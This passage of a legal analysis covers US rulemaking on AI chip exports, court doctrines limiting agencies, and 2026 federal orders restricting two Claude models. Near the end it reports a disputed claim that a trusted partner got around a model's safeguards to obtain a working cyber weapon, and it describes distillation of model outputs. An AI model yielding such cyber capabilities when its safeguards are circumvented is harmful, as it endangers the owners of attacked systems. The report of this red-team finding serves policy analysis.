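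A separate exception for smaller orders let a single customer receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 26.9 million a year. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so a customer could receive about 1,700 of them a year.

The bureau also placed controls on model weights for the first time. The controls covered models trained with more than 100 septillion (10^26) operations whose weights were not public (Defense One, 2025), the same threshold as in the bureau's 2024 proposal on reporting. If a company trained a controlled model abroad on American chips, the bureau claimed authority over those weights too. It also told cloud providers to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they were training.

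None of this applied in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the bureau issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, who headed the bureau, told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

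A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the web version of the release used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF used "initiated". Commerce told GAO that it had begun the rescission but had not yet taken the steps needed to complete it.

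GAO concluded on May 12, 2026, that Commerce's decision to stop enforcing the rule was final, although the planned repeal was not. The decision applied to everyone and suspended legal duties, so it was a "rule" that Commerce should have sent to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion. GAO accepts that argument when an agency sets priorities among cases, but Commerce had stopped enforcing an entire regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. GAO cannot force an agency to comply.

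Pillsbury pointed out that the rule remained legally in effect even though the government had promised not to enforce it. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could in theory seek penalties for exports made during this period. A company that relied on the bureau's announcement would have a strong defense, but a formal repeal would have been safer.

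### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The formal repeal came in another interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing.

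The new rule was meant mainly to close a gap in the older controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still use them by renting time in data centers elsewhere. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

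An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Even at their theoretical peak, that many H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. It applies to the combined computing power of sites that are networked to work as one. The rule also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

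The bureau separately required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. American companies' operations in those countries can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the shipments.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

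Congress directed the President to run export controls primarily through the Commerce Department, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unclear how much of the policy came from the bureau.

### What the government gains and loses

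The best argument for skipping public comment is that advance notice can defeat some rules. A buyer who reads a proposal to restrict chip exports can place large orders before the restriction starts. Skipping comment also lets officials close a loophole as soon as they find it, and they may be relying on intelligence they cannot publish.

These arguments are stronger for the November rule than for the Diffusion Rule. When the bureau issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it gave exporters 120 days to comply, long enough for a buyer to stock up. The clearest benefit of issuing it as an interim rule was that an outgoing administration could put a large policy into law without first publishing a proposal and answering comments.

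The exemption does not guarantee speed either. The government repealed the Diffusion Rule eighteen months after promising to do so. ONC took ten months to move HTI-5 from a published proposal to a final rule, including time for public comment. The government could probably have consulted the public on at least part of the November rule without finishing any later.

When an agency skips public comment, companies lose advance warning of a rule. A data center operator could first read the November rule on a Monday, and exporters had to comply by Thursday. The operator may already have signed contracts and borrowed money on the assumption that it could legally serve its customers. A public proposal would have given it time to plan, but it would also have given Chinese customers time to act before the rule took effect.

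The government loses information when it makes rules without prior comment. Engineers at cloud companies know how data centers share work and whether regulators can clearly define "linked" ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security will hear from them by January, but companies will have started redesigning their systems by then, and no court can make the bureau answer a good objection. The comments on the Diffusion Rule probably made even less difference. The bureau received 67 of them but announced the rule's rescission before the comment period had ended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Industry and allied governments had been protesting, so officials did hear outside views, but mostly through channels that favor those with good access.

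Rules made this way are also easier to undo. ONC adopted the AI model card through notice and comment, and it was still binding in early December 2026, nearly two years into an administration that opposed it. The same administration took one day to shelve the Diffusion Rule, which had been issued without prior comment. Some of this flexibility is useful, because a limit based on chip performance goes out of date quickly. But a company deciding where to build a data center that will run for ten years, or an ally deciding whether to depend on American chips, has good reason to give less weight to a rule that the next President can suspend by press release.

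### Why guidance is quick to issue and quick to withdraw

An agency can issue or withdraw guidance as soon as its officials agree on the text and any White House review is over. The Labor Department took no comments before reversing its view on whether mortgage loan officers were entitled to overtime. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, because an agency that can issue an interpretation without taking comments can also replace it that way.

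When the bureau stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued three guidance documents on the same day. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing diversion, and a warning about advanced Chinese chips. The documents did not create new law, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that companies had to check their customers more carefully as a result. Many export violations depend on what the exporter knew, and a company that has read an official list of warning signs will find it harder to claim it did not suspect anything.

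Guidance sometimes lasts for years because nobody has a strong reason to change it. The bureau advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centers relied on that view for almost 18 years, until the November rule sharply narrowed it.

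In the November rule, the bureau made claims that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. If the bureau tried to penalize the operators of those centers, they could cite its old advice and argue that they had no fair warning. That would help them resist a fine, but it would not give them a right to keep serving the same customers.

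## How courts decide whether an agency has exceeded its statute

A company can make few arguments in court against an export control, but many more against an ordinary regulation. The strongest is that Congress never gave the agency the authority to issue the regulation. An agency that loses on procedure can take more comments and try again, but one that loses on authority needs a different rule or a new statute.

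Judges decide for themselves what an agency's statute means. If the agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance, they also look for clear authorization from Congress. Even a clear statute is invalid if it gives the agency too much of Congress's lawmaking power.

### Who can sue, and for how long

A challenger must show that the rule causes it a concrete injury that a court order would remedy. A developer that needs a license to train its next model would easily meet this test. People who want stricter rules usually have more trouble. For example, someone who fears that a terrorist will misuse an unlicensed model would have to persuade a judge that the danger to them is imminent. The companies that an AI rule burdens are therefore more likely to sue over it than the people it protects.

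The default time limit for challenging a rule is six years, but since 2024 it has been much less of a barrier. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, says it has paid banks hundreds of thousands of dollars in debit card fees (KFGO, *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's rule on those fees dates from 2011, so when Corner Post joined a lawsuit against it in 2021, the lower courts held that the time had run out. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the six years start when the rule first injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it.

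A startup founded in 2035 could therefore challenge an AI rule from 2028. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned of a "tsunami of lawsuits" against settled regulations.

Congress can set a shorter deadline for challenging a particular agency's actions. Most challenges to orders of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, must begin within 60 days. But such a deadline protects a rule less than it used to. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a company sued under a statute can still dispute the FCC's reading of it years later, unless Congress has clearly ruled that out.

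### What happens to an unlawful rule

The usual remedy is vacatur, which sets the rule aside for everyone, not only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited court orders that protect people outside the lawsuit, but it expressly left open whether the APA allows vacatur. A court can also suspend a rule while the case continues, or send it back to the agency without vacating it if the mistake looks easy to fix and removing the rule in the meantime would be disruptive.

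The gap left by a vacated rule can be a problem, as Corner Post's case shows. The truck stop wanted a lower cap on fees, but when Judge Daniel Traynor vacated the rule in August 2025, his ruling would have immediately removed the cap altogether. He put the ruling on hold during the appeal to prevent "a completely unregulated market", according to ABA Banking Journal's *North Dakota federal court vacates Regulation II* (2025). Vacating a rule that required safety tests before the release of an AI model would create the same problem, because developers could immediately release untested models.

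### From *Chevron* to independent judgment

For forty years, courts followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another reading seemed better. In the original case, this allowed President Reagan's EPA to loosen its rules by treating a whole factory as a single source of pollution. A company could then add equipment without a strict review if the factory's total emissions did not rise much.

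*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress had let the fisheries agency require boats to carry observers, but had not said who would pay for them in the herring fishery. The agency required the boat owners to pay, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the APA requires judges to use their independent judgment, and that they must find the best reading of a statute even when it is ambiguous.

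Agencies still have some discretion after *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. Congress can give an agency a choice, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the judge then checks only the limits of that choice and the agency's reasoning. Judges also still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and older decisions that upheld particular rules under *Chevron* remain precedents. Hickman and Wildermuth reject both the view of some early commentators that the decision would destroy agencies' ability to regulate and the view of others that it had only renamed *Chevron* deference.

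An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), its persuasiveness depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Court added in *Loper Bright* that a reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute.

*Skidmore* deference may not amount to much in practice. Brazilian law limited the royalties that 3M's subsidiary there could pay, but the Internal Revenue Service taxed 3M as if the limit did not exist. The Eighth Circuit rejected the regulation behind that tax in October 2025. Tax Controversy 360's *3M Co. v. Commissioner* (2025) concludes that *Skidmore* "is fading", and Bloomberg Government's *When Courts Say No* (2025) expects more courts to reject Treasury regulations. An AI agency should therefore take particular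 care over its first reading of a new statute. If that reading changes with the next President, judges will have little reason to give either version much weight.

### Net neutrality

The FCC's rules on internet providers show how much the change matters for technology. Net neutrality rules forbid providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or taking payment for faster delivery. The FCC can impose these rules on a "telecommunications service", but has much less power over an "information service". Congress defined both terms in 1996, when most internet users connected by telephone.

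| FCC's decision | Its view of broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | The Supreme Court deferred in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | An appeals court deferred in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | The same appeals court deferred in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck it down on January 2, 2025 |

Under *Chevron*, courts upheld opposite readings of the same words. The Sixth Circuit owed the FCC no deference, so it had to decide which reading was correct. Under the 1996 definitions, telecommunications means sending information between points the user chooses, without changing it. An information service offers the "capability" to do things such as retrieve or store information. The judges reasoned that broadband is an information service because providers at least offer people the capability to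 retrieve information from the web.

The FCC's best counterargument was that a broadband customer mostly pays for transmission, and that websites supply the information. Many engineers would agree. After the ruling, a future FCC cannot restore the rules on its own authority when its majority changes. This gives companies stability, but the agency can no longer update an old statute for a technology Congress did not foresee.

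### The debit-fee ruling

Even an express grant of power has limits, as the rest of Corner Post's case shows. In the Durbin Amendment of 2010, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set standards for debit card fees that are "reasonable and proportional" to the bank's costs. Under *Loper Bright*, words like "reasonable" can give an agency flexibility. But Congress also told the agency to consider the incremental cost of processing each transaction and to exclude costs "not specific to a particular electronic debit transaction".

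In its 2011 rule, the Federal Reserve let banks recover fixed processing costs, fraud losses, the cost of monitoring transactions and card network fees. It capped the total at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, or 23.5 cents on a $50 sale. Banks that met fraud-prevention standards could add a cent. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld this approach under *Chevron* in 2014.

On October 26, 2026, the Eighth Circuit unanimously held that the Federal Reserve must rewrite its cap on debit card swipe fees, as Law360's *8th Circ. Says Fed Must Rewrite Debit Swipe-Fee Cap* reports. KFGO quotes the court's finding that the board was "considering what it was supposed to ignore". The court also rejected a single cap that applied regardless of what a transaction cost. The board had argued that tailoring fees to each transaction would be too complicated. That may well be true, but an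 agency cannot set aside an instruction from Congress because it is inconvenient. The ruling will not take effect until the board has had a chance to appeal further.

Judges can disagree when they interpret a statute independently. A federal judge in Kentucky upheld the same rule, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* that the Sixth Circuit was due to hear a second challenge in October. Under *Chevron*, the agency's reading would usually have prevailed everywhere. Now a rule can be lawful in one part of the country and unlawful in another until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. A developer that sells one AI model nationwide could face that uncertainty for years.

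### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the EPA to set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had traditionally looked for ways to make each plant run more cleanly, but in its 2015 Clean Power Plan it decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. It expected coal's share of the country's electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

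The Court accepted that the word "system" could include this, but held by six votes to three that the EPA needed clear authorization from Congress and did not have it. The agency had found a new power in a rarely used part of an old statute, the power would have reshaped a large industry, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in her dissent that Congress uses broad words so that an agency can respond to new problems. She called such doctrines "get-out-of-text-free cards". She added that the industry had met the plan's target without the plan, which makes it seem less transformative.

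The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. President Trump had imposed them on nearly every trading partner, at rates that reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods, under a 1977 emergency statute that lets a President "regulate ... importation". The Court held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorize any tariffs.

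All six justices in the majority agreed on an argument from the statute's wording. Congress listed nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", and none of them concerns raising money. When Congress grants a power to impose tariffs, it normally mentions duties and sets limits. The statute also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the verb "regulate" could hardly include taxation.

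Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts noted that no President had used the statute for tariffs in its half century. The stakes were also far larger than in earlier cases. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, while the case on President Biden's attempt to cancel student debt involved $430 billion. Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies, because officials who gain power from emergencies have a reason to declare them.

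Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts answered that Congress alone holds the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, but he left open how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". An agency that defended an AI rule on national security grounds would try to use that open question to argue that the doctrine does not apply.

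Supporters of the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch has described it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, which suggests that courts should insist on explicit words. In a 2023 opinion, Barrett treated it as common sense about how to interpret instructions. If parents give a babysitter a credit card and tell her to make sure the children have fun, she can buy them ice cream, but she should not take them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. Barrett also thinks context can make up for some missing words, so the trip would seem more reasonable if the parents had left tickets to the park on the kitchen counter.

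### How much power Congress can give away

Courts very rarely strike down a statute because Congress delegated too much power to an agency. Since 1928, the test has been whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has found that Congress failed this test only twice, both times in 1935. Judges have accepted principles as loose as an instruction to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest".

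Opponents of broad delegation hoped for a stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the FCC to collect money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no maximum, and the FCC relied on a private nonprofit company to calculate how much the programs would need each quarter.

Kagan wrote for six justices that Congress's delegation to the FCC was constitutional. Congress had told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the programs, which rules out both too little and too much. It had also described who should benefit and what kinds of service to support. The Court refused to require a numerical limit, partly because Congress could meet such a requirement with an absurdly high number. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented, arguing that the FCC was in effect setting a tax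 and that Congress itself must decide how much to tax.

The Supreme Court accepted the private company's role because the company works for the FCC. It follows the agency's rules, cannot make policy and sends its estimates to the FCC, which can change them before setting the charge. The Court also rejected a lower court's reasoning that the broad delegation and the company's role together violated the Constitution even if neither did alone.

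This is useful for AI oversight because much of the expertise is outside government. An agency could hire private laboratories to test models and recommend which ones pass, as long as officials review the results and make the decision. But a consortium of leading developers could not write rules that bind its smaller rivals. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers set hours and wages for the whole industry, objecting in particular that those producers competed with the companies they would control.

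### A license to train large models

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency to fund safety research and publish voluntary test methods, and authorizes it to "prescribe such rules as are necessary to carry out this Act". A few years later, tests on a new model alarm the agency's scientists. After full notice and comment, the agency issues a regulation requiring a license to train any model with more than 10^26 operations.

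Mark and Scher have no doubt that a system like this would trigger the major questions doctrine. They cite the technology's importance, with more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024, and note that no agency has specific power over what AI models can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish standards but not enforce them. The Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict what companies may release. Case law also supports their argument, since no agency has ever licensed the training of software, and members of Congress have proposed AI licensing since 2023 but Congress has not passed it.

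The agency has a stronger reply than this suggests, because the size of an industry is a poor measure of the size of a rule. Otherwise, every rule about banks or hospitals would be a major question. This license might affect a dozen companies, while the vaccine mandate that the Court blocked in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) covered 84 million workers. The lack of precedent is also weak evidence against the agency, since it could not have used the power before such models existed.

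The agency would also be regulating within its usual field. On the day the Court blocked the general vaccine mandate, it upheld one for about ten million health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), because protecting patients was already the health secretary's job. If the agency could show a link to foreign threats, it might win over some of the justices who dissented in the tariff case.

These are serious arguments, but they would probably not save the license, because the agency would lose on the wording of its statute before a court reached the major questions doctrine. The statute covers research and voluntary methods, and a clause about carrying out that work does not, on its best reading, include a power to forbid training. Kagan's approach to the tariff statute would lead to the same result without the doctrine. Mark and Scher are therefore probably right about the outcome,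 though the doctrine would matter most for a statute with broader wording.

| What Congress writes | Likely result for a licensing rule |
|---|---|
| The agency may issue rules "necessary to carry out" a research program | Unlawful on the best reading of the statute |
| The agency shall set "standards to protect the public from unreasonable risks from AI models" | Uncertain. Required tests would have a good chance, but a ban on training without permission would face the major questions doctrine |
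| "No person may train a covered model without a license." The agency shall define covered models and grant a license if the applicant shows there is no unreasonable risk to public safety | Lawful. The court would mainly check the agency's reasoning about the definition and the tests |
| The same, but covered models must use at least 10^26 operations, and the agency lowers the figure to 10^25 | Unlawful, however good the agency's reasons, because Congress set the limit |
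| The agency may regulate AI "in whatever manner it considers best" | Doubtful under the nondelegation doctrine, unless a court finds a principle elsewhere in the statute |

The second version would be the closest case. On Barrett's view, a court could look at the whole statute, and a license would seem much more natural if Congress had also provided for inspections, appeals and penalties. A judge who followed Gorsuch would look for the word "license" or something equally clear. Mark and Scher think that Congress need not spell out each policy, but that the statute must make clear that such policies fall within the agency's authority.

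The fourth version shows that more detail is not always safer. A fixed computation threshold protects small developers from a zealous agency, but it also stops the agency from responding when a model trained with a tenth of that computation is just as dangerous. Congress could avoid this by setting an initial threshold and letting the agency change it after a stated finding about capabilities.

### Agencies and state AI laws

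The same limits apply when an agency tries to stop states from regulating. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state AI laws. He directed the chairman of the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He also directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement within 90 days explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

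Neither step could displace a state law by itself, since opening a proceeding imposes no standard and a policy statement is only guidance.

The FCC's main problem is that its authority covers communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is neither a telephone line nor a transmitter. A chatbot that people reach through the internet looks at most like an information service, over which the commission has little power. The FCC lost a similar argument after it repealed net neutrality in 2017 and tried to bar states from adopting their own versions. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but vacated the bar on state rules, because an agency without power to regulate an activity generally has no power to stop states from regulating it. California later enforced its own net neutrality law. A national disclosure standard for every AI developer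 would also invite a major questions challenge, since the FCC would be claiming authority over a new industry under a 1934 statute.

The FTC has clear authority over deception by AI companies, so its position is somewhat stronger. If a state required a model to give false answers, a company could not easily obey both the state and the FTC Act. But few state laws require deception, and a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without deceiving its customers.

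A court would also decide for itself whether state law conflicts with federal law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the FDA had declared, in the introduction to a rule, that its approval of drug labels preempted state-law suits. It had earlier told the states the opposite, and it had not asked for comments on the change. The Supreme Court gave the declaration no weight. A court could easily treat an FTC policy statement issued without public comment the same way.

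Agencies can preempt state law when Congress has given them authority over the subject. Illinois passed a law restricting the fees banks charge merchants on card payments. In September 2026 a federal judge found that new rules from the National Credit Union Administration would bar the state from enforcing the law against federal credit unions, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Judge adds credit unions to Illinois swipe fee injunction*. Those credit unions have federal charters, and the agency supervises them. The position of national banks was less settled. Their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had issued formal preemption determinations, and Consumer Finance Monitor expected the case to become an important early test of such claims after *Loper Bright*, in *Seventh Circuit hits reset button in Illinois interchange fee litigation* (2026). No AI developer has a federal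 charter, and no federal agency supervises AI developers the way these agencies supervise credit unions and national banks.

### The limits also bind an agency that deregulates

Courts also apply these limits when an agency tries to reduce regulation. Congress had required every carrier to file its rates with the FCC, but the commission excused most long-distance telephone companies under a clause that let it "modify" the requirement. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "modify" means to change moderately, and that Congress was highly unlikely to have let the agency decide whether to regulate an industry's rates at all. Roberts later cited the case in *West Virginia v. EPA* as support for the major questions doctrine.

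*Loper Bright* also limits agencies when they repeal rules. An agency that follows the White House's instruction to repeal unlawful regulations gets no deference on its claim that the old rule was illegal. If a judge finds that the statute did authorize the rule, and the agency gave no other reason for the repeal, the repeal fails, because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave.

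ONC avoided this risk when it removed the AI model card, because it gave policy reasons for a choice that Congress had left to the agency. If Congress had written the model card into the statute, only Congress could have removed it, whatever ONC's reasons.

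## Federal orders to a single AI company in 2026

A company can challenge the legal authority, procedure and reasoning behind a published regulation. It loses much of that protection when the government acts against it alone, by letter. Two departments acted this way in 2026 against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March, and the Commerce Department restricted two new Claude models in June. Neither department relied on a new statute or a published rule about AI models.

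### The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department acted. The order's voluntary framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* (2026).

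Because the benchmarks are classified, developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered. The Congressional Research Service says that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. It also warns that attackers could target the federal systems that store their answers.

Under the order's text on the White House website, "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the source of such a power, but they can still use another law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. A developer could not sue to enforce the statement about licensing, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

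A licensing system would have required statutory authority, as the law and policy site Just Security noted, and the Commerce Department soon claimed to have it.

### The letter of June 12

The Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before publishing broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

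Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

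He cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

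Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both versions and notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

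In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any such technique. It also said the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

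Outsiders cannot settle this because the government has not published its assessment. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong point, especially since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. But the company accepted that no developer can yet block every such technique and that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. An official who saw one safeguard fail could reasonably worry that other techniques would get through too.

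The department eased its controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed selected organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he mentioned in his letter, without elaborating, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had also agreed by June 30 to look for security risks and address them proactively.

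### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The department needed something that export law controls. A model's weights are the clearest candidate, but customers use Claude over the internet, and the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including some researchers needed to fix the problem.

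Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department probably did not use its list of controlled items, because the category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had rescinded. The rule was in fact still part of the regulations in June, but to use it, officials would have had to revive a control they had publicly condemned, and that control would not have applied to ordinary users.

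Lutnick named the Claude models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. By statute, "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not say which item the models were necessary for.

Even if a model is controlled technology, export regulations cover its use only if that use counts as an export. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code. This is called a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country.

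The Harvard essay argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user sees the reply but never the weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its long-standing advice that cloud computing was not an export also supports the essay's argument.

The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal a lot. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories have copied its models' abilities this way.

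The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated form called object code. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If that slow and imperfect process does not count as a release, distillation probably does not either.

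Opponents of the letter also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would give the bureau power over remote access. They say Congress would not need the bill if the bureau already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the regulations, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

Some of the arguments against the letter also conflict with each other. The essay suggests that Anthropic might use an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, but if customers who use Fable never receive the technology, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

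The last problem is that Lutnick's letter restricted all foreign persons, including Canadians and Japanese, although the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person on that basis.

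### The best case for the Commerce Department

The department's strongest authority is probably section 4817. Congress gave "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control, so the department did not have to publish a rule first. A new model can quickly gain an ability that nobody has had time to list, and interim controls are meant for such situations.

The department can also defend the letter's breadth. A Chinese intelligence officer could easily open an account through a front company in Canada, and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. If the safeguards did not work, a restriction limited to a few countries might have achieved little.

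Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of access. Instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology, and the model plainly releases its answers to the user. On this theory, the department could justify banning all foreign access as a precaution if the safeguards really were inadequate. He considered the legal basis plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. The letter names the models, not a category of answer, which makes the theory harder to use.

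Section 4817's conditions could also hurt the department. The section covers technologies that an interagency process has identified, and Congress required that process to include public comment. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if "is informed" letters generally don't need that review, the department would have trouble relying on section 4817 if no earlier review had identified models like these.

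The wording of the regulations supports the argument that remote use is not a release better than it supports the department's position. The department might still win in court. Judges owe an agency no deference under *Loper Bright*, but that standard comes from the APA, most of which does not apply to export control. A challenger would have to show an obvious violation, and a court may not find one where specialists disagree.

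### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to vacate the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

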